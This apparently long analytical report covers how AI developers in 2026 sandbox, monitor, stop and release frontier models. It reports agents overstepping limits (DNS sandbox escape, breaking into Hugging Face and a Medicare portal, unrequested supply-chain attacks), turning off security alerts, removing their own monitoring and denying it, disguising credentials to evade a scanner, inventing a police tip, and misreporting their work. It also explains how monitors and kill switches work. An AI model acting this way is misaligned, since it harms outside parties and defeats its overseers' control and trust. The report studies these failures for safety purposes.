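Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to maintain a safety buffer between tests. Its original policy required testing every three months, with a sixfold buffer so that a model could be scaled up considerably after a test without becoming dangerous. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict with confidence how much a model would improve. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly.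 A longer interval may well produce better tests, but it requires a larger buffer, and Anthropic had found that it could not measure the existing one in that domain.

The forum post on OpenAI's framework criticises the company for having no buffer. OpenAI accepts that its tests give a lower bound on a model's ability. But a developer needs an upper bound to conclude that a model is safe. The post suggests estimating one by adding a conservative allowance for better elicitation and better tests.

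METR took something closer to this approach in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. An evaluator can compare the top of such a range, rather than the middle, with the level that would cause concern. METR had also considered whether further incremental development of an earlier, similar model would be risky, so its conclusion stayed useful for longer than a judgment about that model alone. The method depends on having a usable range, and for Sol the top of the range was either 40 hours or 11,400 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

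### Delay, routine and moving thresholds

Critics of precaution object that it will often be unnecessary. If Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold all along, Anthropic blocked some harmless questions and used computing power unnecessarily. The drawbacks were greater with Astra. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate security work, and even long tasks unrelated to security. A defender who can't use the model may leave a flaw unfixed, so precaution can create some danger as well as expense.

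Another reason for a lighter touch, according to the same forum post, is that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be discovered before large-scale misuse, at least for models the developer can withdraw. If so, a release is less risky than it looks, because the developer could correct a mistake in time. The 2026 incidents cast doubt on this, since OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Too much caution is also easier to reverse than too little, because a company can remove an unnecessary classifier in a week but cannot recall a stolen model or undo an epidemic.

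Another worry is that precaution becomes routine. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating all its recent leading models as High in biology, although the evidence about them was still mixed. They did worse than the median expert at correcting errors in published laboratory procedures but better at solving problems in virology experiments. The trial by Hong and colleagues had found no clear benefit for novices from mid-2025 models.

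Routine precaution isn't bad in itself, because safeguards cost much less to apply to a tenth model than to a first. But it makes the label less informative, because the public can't distinguish a model that barely raised a doubt from one that is far past the threshold. It also gives the company less reason to pay for a study that would settle whether the model has crossed it. Developers can limit this loss of information by continuing to test each model against the next threshold up, as Anthropic did when it ruled out the need for Level 4 protections for Claude Opus 4.

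The most serious objection is that companies rewrite their thresholds and standards as their models approach them. In May 2025, the month it first used its Level 3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, and after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. A year later it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern".

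Developers will have to revise some thresholds because they write them before seeing a model that comes near them. Anthropic made its policy easier to check when it clarified what it meant by doubling progress, and a company that refused to correct an ambiguous threshold would deserve criticism too. But a company has the most to gain from a more lenient rule when one of its models is about to break the old one. It could remove much of the suspicion that it changed the rule to suit that model by judging any model already in testing under the old wording and applying the new wording only to later models. Anthropic at least keeps a public, dated log of its changes, so outsiders can check what it changed and which models it was about to release.

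## How developers decide what a system may be connected to

Developers have to run a model to find out which thresholds it has crossed, and running it means connecting it to something. Even a training run needs computers, software and usually tools, and developers have to choose which networks those tools can reach. They make this choice well before deciding whether to release the model, and with much less knowledge of it.

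A model that the public never uses can therefore harm outsiders. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on safety standards, compares the Hugging Face attack to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board.

The article also describes less visible dangers. Researchers often work with versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards, so a malicious employee or an intruder could use one for a cyberattack. Models also write much of the code developers use to build and monitor later models. A model could sabotage that work by altering a few results, and nobody outside the company would see it.

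An older answer is to keep the system confined. Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI* recounts that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, distinguished "capability control", which restricts what an AI can do, from "motivation selection", which shapes what it wants. Confinement is a form of capability control, and sandboxes are a common example. It is attractive because it could work even on a system with bad goals. But a developer who wants a useful system must eventually relax the confinement, and must decide what evidence would justify doing so.

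### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes how the company relaxes confinement in steps. A model starts in research, moves to internal deployment, in which staff use it for real work, and then to external deployment, in which people outside the company use it. Four layers of protection apply throughout, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists:

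- Alignment: training the model to behave as its developers intend.
- Security and sandboxing: limiting the files, tools and networks the model can reach.
- Blocking safeguards: judging requests and actions, and stopping dangerous ones.
- Monitoring and response: looking for abnormal behaviour, investigating it and intervening.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Layers that matter most | What OpenAI checks before the next stage |
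|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Tools and saved web pages in a sandbox | Sandboxing and monitoring | Alignment, and how easily monitors can catch bad behaviour |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring | Further safety tests, including outside tests of the most capable models, and alerts from staff use |
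| External deployment | Whatever customers give it access to | Alignment, blocking safeguards and investigation of misuse | No further stage |

OpenAI relies on sandboxes during research because it can't yet rely on alignment. The models haven't finished safety training, and researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem. Training also involves enormous numbers of actions that no one reviews individually.

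A model's reach grows most when OpenAI deploys it internally, because the model leaves the sandbox and its mistakes can directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions. It also replays recorded sessions from Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. By default, staff who use Codex must also use a tool that checks risky actions and refers them back to the user.

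Alignment therefore matters much more at the stage where the model gains the most access. An agent that can edit a company's code may be able to edit the software that monitors it. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports two failures from early October. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off alerts to the security team during an internal programming task, and an agent running Astra removed its own monitoring software and then denied doing so. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but had taken ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

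At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new connection or release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice. Outsiders test the most capable models before release, but the company decides internally whether to connect a model to its own systems.

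### Training without live internet

On October 23, OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models without access to the live internet. The policy also covers most evaluations. According to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI had spent several months securing its research systems and had built an "offline world", a saved copy of part of the web. Models can practise searching, browsing and using applications there without accessing real websites.

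A model had already found a way out of this offline environment on September 20. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes an agent that, like the one in the Medicare case, had only an ordinary research task. It had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and it failed to reach search engines directly. It then discovered that DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses, was still passing queries to the outside, and used this to put questions to a public chatbot.

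OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but staff had to stop it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It blocked the escape route in two independent layers and decided not to resume training the model involved.

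During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack copies of its research systems. The agents escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to separate a program from the computer it runs on, and found hidden ways to communicate between machines that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had kept some outside connections for measurement, logging and authentication services. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access in almost all of these services.

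OpenAI's own summary, which sounds more reassuring, reports that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Both findings can be true, because the sandbox leaked but somebody would probably have noticed. The sandbox's safety therefore depended on monitoring and on stopping the run promptly. On September 20 the monitoring had worked, but the run was not stopped promptly.

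OpenAI has since fixed flaws in its own systems and in widely used open-source software, though Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes. OpenAI also accepts that stronger models may find weaknesses that current ones missed, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Any sandbox test that uses existing models has this limitation, because training is meant to produce a better model. OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep repeating the attacks as its models improve.

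OpenAI intends to keep the policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company did not describe those improvements. It could have committed to a specific condition, such as waiting until its attacking agents had failed several thousand times in a row. Without a stated condition, outsiders will not be able to tell whether OpenAI reconnected its models because they had become safe or because isolation had become inconvenient.

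### Monitoring and stopping

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use and its most advanced training runs. It did not monitor every test in which a model used tools, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking such a test. The rules that OpenAI announced on August 18 closed this gap for its stronger models.

Under these rules, detectors examine the model's internal activity every time it produces a piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and written reasoning as a whole. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

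OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. At that rate, every 100 chips running models would require about 20 more for monitoring, or a sixth of the total. A company could reduce this overhead by monitoring only a sample of its runs, but it might miss a dangerous one.

OpenAI tested the expanded system on recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but its builders already knew about the attack. The September escape was a fairer test because nobody had planned it.

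*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs that OpenAI introduced in November. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model has to check with Control Room whether that job may continue. If staff or a monitoring system cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. Stopping the job doesn't depend on the researcher's own program, and if Control Room fails, every request is refused. Jobs that use agents also need an approved safety case, a structured argument that they are safe enough to run.

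OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but this would make little difference if people still took as long to decide. Under the August targets, a serious case could take 30 minutes to reach staff and another 30 to assess:

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 1 hour

Control Room's delay is about 1% of that total. An hour would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took many hours to gain control of the company's infrastructure. It would have been too slow in Anthropic's tests, where Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran in about an hour. How much the new system helps will also depend on how often it stops harmless work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many false alarms have led to a stop.

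Monitoring also depends on reliable records. On September 29 OpenAI recommended storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would address the altered entries that METR discovered in the July transcripts. OpenAI also recommended tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and penalising attempts to exploit the testing environment. These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not how staff or customers use models.

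### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

OpenAI's experience with one internal model shows why tests before staff use are not enough. The model, which OpenAI designed to work by itself for very long periods, had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It passed the existing checks, and OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that those checks missed.

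In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

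In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it disguised the credential and stated openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time could miss the model's goal.

OpenAI paused staff access to the model, turned its failures into new tests, and trained it to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

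The case is good evidence that the earlier tests were inadequate, because a model that works for days has far more chances to find a weakness than one that stops after a few attempts. It is weaker evidence that the repairs were enough, because OpenAI built the new tests from failures it had already seen, and only a few weeks had passed since it restored access. The contest entry also came from an internal evaluation, so the model got onto the public internet while OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI published its account on July 20, the day it discovered that other models had attacked Hugging Face during a test.

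### Anthropic's restrictions and the government's role

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, responded to the break-ins during the company's own tests and the UK AI Security Institute's. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The company blamed poor operational security, but also its models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

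Anthropic then looked beyond cybersecurity tests and found more misconduct. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes several cases. When a scientific tool on a university's website returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the tool and ran commands on the university's server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form even though Anthropic had told it to stop before submitting. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, but they never acted on it because it was flagged as spam. Some of the affected websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal.

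On October 9 Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some tests offline and abandoned others. It also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. Anthropic's new tools for detecting and blocking misconduct stopped all the reported cases when it tried them, but like OpenAI's replay, this tested only failures the company already knew about. Anthropic's condition for lifting the restriction is slightly more specific than OpenAI's, but Anthropic still judges what counts as reliable.

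By October, both companies had paused work several times.

| When in 2026 | Developer | What it paused | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | OpenAI | Staff use of the long-running model | It had evaded restrictions |
| Late July | OpenAI | Research jobs in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The attack and Astra's hacking ability |
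| By August 31 | Anthropic | Some training and cybersecurity tests | Unauthorised actions during tests |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The escape from the offline world |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their usual work. Although developers had written most of their rules in terms of model capabilities, all the pauses followed misconduct by a model, and only OpenAI's August pause was also a response to a capability threshold.

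Governments have had much less influence on these decisions. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* mentions a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems, prompted by Anthropic's disclosures, but gives no terms. A presidential order from June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their leading models 30 days before any other organisation. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the order expressly bars its use to require government approval. The scheme is a check before release, so a model could break out of its training environment long before the government saw it. When the White House unveiled another order and an industry accord in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House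 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### The cost of isolation

Physically separating AI data centres from the internet would be the most thorough solution. Adler told Fortune that research teams would then practically have to move into the data centres. He also questioned whether the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company acting alone. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI said in September that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments in which it happens. Each change could leave something open by mistake.

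OpenAI compromises by letting researchers direct experiments remotely while the models run in an offline environment. This avoids most of the inconvenience Adler described, but it keeps some of the connections in which the attacking agents found weaknesses. His doubt about acting alone is harder to answer, because a company that isolates its models bears the full burden while its rivals' models can still attack the same outsiders. Isolation does protect people from that company's own models, and with restrictions at both Anthropic and OpenAI, neither is now acting entirely alone.

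Isolation may also make models less useful. OpenAI claims that live access is unnecessary for training and most evaluations, but it sells agents that browse websites and use applications. Saved pages cannot reproduce everything those agents will encounter. Isolation may also make tests less realistic. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute had left its agents online so that they could find their own tools. An evaluator who removes that access may underestimate what the model could do for a criminal.

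A model trained only on copies of websites might also learn to assume that the websites it meets are not real. Mythos 5 published malicious software partly because it wrongly concluded that its surroundings were staged. No evidence yet shows that offline training makes this mistake more common, but developers could check for it before connecting a model to the live web.

OpenAI's main argument for early connection is that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers need to learn from limited use. Its experience with the long-running model supports this, but limited use is safe only if staff are watching and can undo any damage. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry from GitHub, but other contestants and one of Anthropic's models had already seen it and built on it. The entry was a better way to train a small model, so nobody was hurt, but stolen data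 or a working cyberattack could spread in the same way. OpenAI can also learn from limited use without a live connection during training, by keeping a model offline until it has passed its tests and then letting a few people use it under supervision.

### The ability at which the rules begin

OpenAI's August monitoring rules cover reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they cover every use of tools. The strictest security rules apply to Astra, to models built for hacking and to all other hacking-related work. By November the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. The ban on live internet during training applies to "frontier" models, a term with no fixed level of ability.

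These rules start to apply far below human level, by most definitions. The monitoring rule is easy to understand because it uses a named model, Sol, as its starting point, but it does not specify which of Sol's abilities count. A model could be worse than Sol at most tasks but better at escaping a sandbox.

Anthropic's October restriction applies to internal evaluations generally, wherever a model falls on such a scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller and cheaper models, submitted a form it had been told to leave alone. Doing so took only ordinary skill and a connection to the website. A rule that began at Sol's level would not have covered Haiku 4.5.

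## How developers judge that a system is safe to release

Once a model is released, some people will try to misuse it, and others will connect it to systems the developer knows nothing about. The company that built the model usually decides whether it is safe enough to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes that decision in enough detail to follow it from the first test result to launch.

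### From a test result to a launch

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, which reports the company's safety findings and was published in March 2026, describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking ability.

OpenAI's decision starts with a Capabilities Report. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using its strongest settings and the best available tools. The Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a slower study, such as a laboratory trial. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and hacking, and saw no plausible chance that it was High in self-improvement.

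A High rating leads to a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the planned release could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and assess how well those work and how much risk remains. They can argue that misuse is controlled because the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to trick it, because monitoring would catch misusers before they did too much harm, or because only trustworthy people will have access. Most launches need few new safeguards. For example, OpenAI reused its biology safeguards from GPT-5 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and built on the safeguards against hacking from GPT-5.3-Codex.

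OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but now considers that method flawed. A model that refused every test question would have looked harmless even if a simple trick could get it to answer.

The advisory group then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. Its recommendations are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It must also consider what other companies' models already make possible.

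The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, along with the chair, who has the final say on any decision the group has to make. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

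OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, and the people it advises choose its members. The board is the real check on the chief executive and can reverse a decision to launch, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to wait for the board's approval first. A reversal after launch wouldn't undo any harm the model had already done.

The whole procedure is harder to do well in a hurry. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions 2025 reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for preparedness at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

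### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

OpenAI may release a High model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company doesn't attach a number to this phrase. Suppose that people make 10,000 dangerous requests, that refusals and filters stop 99% of them, and that monitoring catches 90% of the remaining users before they can do any harm:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10

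Ten successes might be tolerable if each helped someone break into a small website, but would be far too many if each helped someone start an epidemic. The calculation also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but a person skilled enough to get past the filters is probably better than average at avoiding monitors. If monitoring caught only half of these people, 50 would succeed instead of ten.

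OpenAI sets a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard but doesn't commit in its framework to publishing those levels. It does promise to publish its reasons for releasing a model and information about the safeguards, redacted where necessary. Outsiders can therefore learn which safeguards a model has without learning how often OpenAI allows them to fail.

Even a very low failure rate in testing may be too high for a product with millions of users, because it can still produce many failures. Using recorded conversations, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its policy on harassment, before counting any other safeguards. That is 466 violations per million outputs. The same arithmetic applies to requests that are far more dangerous than harassment.

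### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries make this judgment with a safety case, which OpenAI already requires for research jobs that use agents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to deployment in a given context, so a case for one use may not cover another. The developer must show why the system is safe, and a lack of evidence that it is dangerous is not enough.

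*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Someone still has to choose how much risk is acceptable, because a safety case doesn't set that limit. A good safety case does make it easier to find the weakest part of the argument that the system is safe.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer could make that a system is safe. The three that apply to current systems closely match the claims OpenAI allows in its Safeguards Reports.

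| Argument | Evidence for it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The system cannot do the harm | It fails well-designed tests of the necessary skills | Better elicitation, new tools or a more capable successor |
| People and safeguards would prevent the harm | Skilled attackers fail to get past the sandbox, filters and monitors | A model that is better at hacking, or a route nobody thought of |
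| The system can be trusted not to do the harm | It behaves well in many realistic situations | A model that recognises tests and behaves differently elsewhere |

A developer can combine these arguments. Clymer and colleagues also consider a fourth argument, for much more powerful systems, in which developers defer to AI advisers that have earned their trust.

Arguing that a system is unable to do harm is the simplest approach because it works whatever the system's goals are, but it is also the first to fail as models improve. In April 2025 OpenAI said it had so far been confident that its models were safe to deploy because it thought they were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Three months later it could no longer rule out High ability in biology, and by September 2026 it had rated Astra Critical in hacking. A developer can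 still argue that Astra is unable to do some other kind of harm, but that doesn't justify giving strangers access to its hacking skills.

The developer then has to rely on prevention, which also gets harder as models improve. The Hugging Face attack convinced OpenAI that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

Evidence that a model is trustworthy is harder to collect, because a deceptive model would also behave well. Developers can learn more if they can read a model's reasoning and the reasoning is honest. OpenAI tests whether a model can control its written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. A model that can't do this would probably struggle to disguise a plan. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2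 Thinking.

Results were less clear in another set of tests, which measured how well a monitor could detect misconduct from a model's reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking did somewhat worse overall than GPT-5 Thinking, and one of the two tests with the largest drops was about scheming. OpenAI reviewed examples by hand and attributed much of the drop to a mismatch between the monitor and the program that graded the answers. It decided to leave those two tests out of future reports until it had fixed them. That may be the right decision for faulty tests, but in the meantime a safety case would have less evidence about deception, and such evidence is already scarce.

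In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before frontier training runs continue, and described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

The Indian Express reports that the guidelines accompanying the proposal include checking training data by hand and hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. If a grader could see the reasoning, it might penalise the model for writing down a plan to cheat. The model could then learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and monitors would lose their best evidence. Because the guidelines don't extend past training, OpenAI has asked for the most formal argument at a stage before release.

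A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The evaluators can see unreleased models, source code and training data, which should make it much harder for OpenAI to overlook a weak argument, but this access doesn't give them the power to stop a launch.

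### Release by degrees

A developer can release a model with limits on who can use it, what it will do for them, or both.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. But because anyone could download each published version, OpenAI could not have recalled one that proved harmful. It could only have withheld the larger versions that were still unpublished.

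More recent releases have mostly kept the model on the developer's own servers. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In June 2026 it released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Two products with the same underlying skills can therefore have very different risks, so a safety judgment about one may not hold for the other.

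OpenAI limited both who could use Astra and what it would do. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's hacking ability before deployment. The rollout began on September 3 with a limited group of organisations, and OpenAI planned to extend it within days to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got access to the model's full abilities.

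One reason to release a model to a small group first is that the group is likely to include fewer attackers. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 would use the model for a serious attack. The expected number of attackers is 0.01 among 100 organisations, but 100 among a million customers. Vetting the 100 organisations carefully should reduce the risk further. Staff can also investigate suspicious use by hand when the group is small. The main weakness is that an attacker could steal an approved organisation's login.

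Vetting customers protects much less against a model that exceeds its instructions, because a trustworthy customer's agent can still attack someone. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) on targets nobody had asked it to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. All the attacks took place in simulation.

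This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that Astra never attacked a forbidden target in tests where Sol often had. One possible explanation is that AISI's figures count completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. If Sol tried as often but failed more, Astra would look worse without being more inclined to misbehave. The two sets of tests also used different tasks, and a model can behave well in one setting but not in another. The public version should complete fewer attacks with the classifiers on, but AISI's figure can't establish how many fewer. The figure does show that Astra's release depended heavily on safeguards outside the model, because the model did not reliably refrain from attacks without them.

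### The model that OpenAI held back

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

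According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in another respect by becoming less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. The two changes may well be connected. Customers want an agent that keeps going when a web page fails to load, but an agent trained to get past obstacles may also try to get past deliberate restrictions. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal had done much the same when the portal refused its requests.

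OpenAI held this model back because of how it tended to behave. Reaching a capability threshold would not have been enough to stop the release, since the company had already released a model rated Critical with safeguards it considered adequate.

The decision is good evidence that a failed alignment test can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if stopping one were very costly. The cost here was probably limited, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later releases, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the announcement. The AI commentator thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that chief executive Sam Altman called the decision a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Deception and overstepping make a product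 worse as well as more dangerous, so holding the model back served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest. The two would conflict much more over a model that customers loved and that was also very good at helping terrorists.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

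The reasoning depends on marginal risk. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts at misuse, while the safeguards on a rival's equally capable model stop only 50%. Criminals will mostly use the rival's model. OpenAI's strict safeguards then inconvenience honest customers without preventing many attacks, so a somewhat looser filter might do more good than harm.

Every developer can reason this way, so the least careful one could end up setting the standard for all of them. In this example, OpenAI could let its safeguards fall to 60% and still be more protective than its rival, although 40 times as many attempts would succeed on its model. A third company could then point to two weakly protected models instead of one. OpenAI's rule against meaningfully increasing overall risk should limit this, but each small reduction in safeguards will look less meaningful as the baseline gets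 worse.

OpenAI's clause also makes much more sense for misuse than for a model's own misconduct. A criminal who wants help with an attack will use one model or another, so a second model adds little risk. But if an agent breaks into a hospital's network of its own accord, that harm is additional, whatever other companies have released. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards against a misaligned model, though the clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and misconduct.

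Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this commitment in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

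There is some logic in promising to pause only with a lead, because a company four months ahead of its rivals can delay a dangerous capability by up to four months, while a company with no lead can hardly delay it at all. But even without a lead, a pause prevents accidents with the company's own model and leaves thieves one less copy to steal. It may also make it easier for rivals to stop, since each of them fears the others too. The condition also means that the promise lapses when competition is close, which is when commercial pressure is greatest and the public most needs the promise.

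Both companies have since slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was independent of any safety incident. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop developing or deploying systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. The pause and the delay are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but they lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

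OpenAI instead cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common standards, under which careful companies would not lose ground, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Shared rules would address the strongest argument for competitor clauses, because no company could point to a less careful rival. OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce its proposed limits or what role governments would have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

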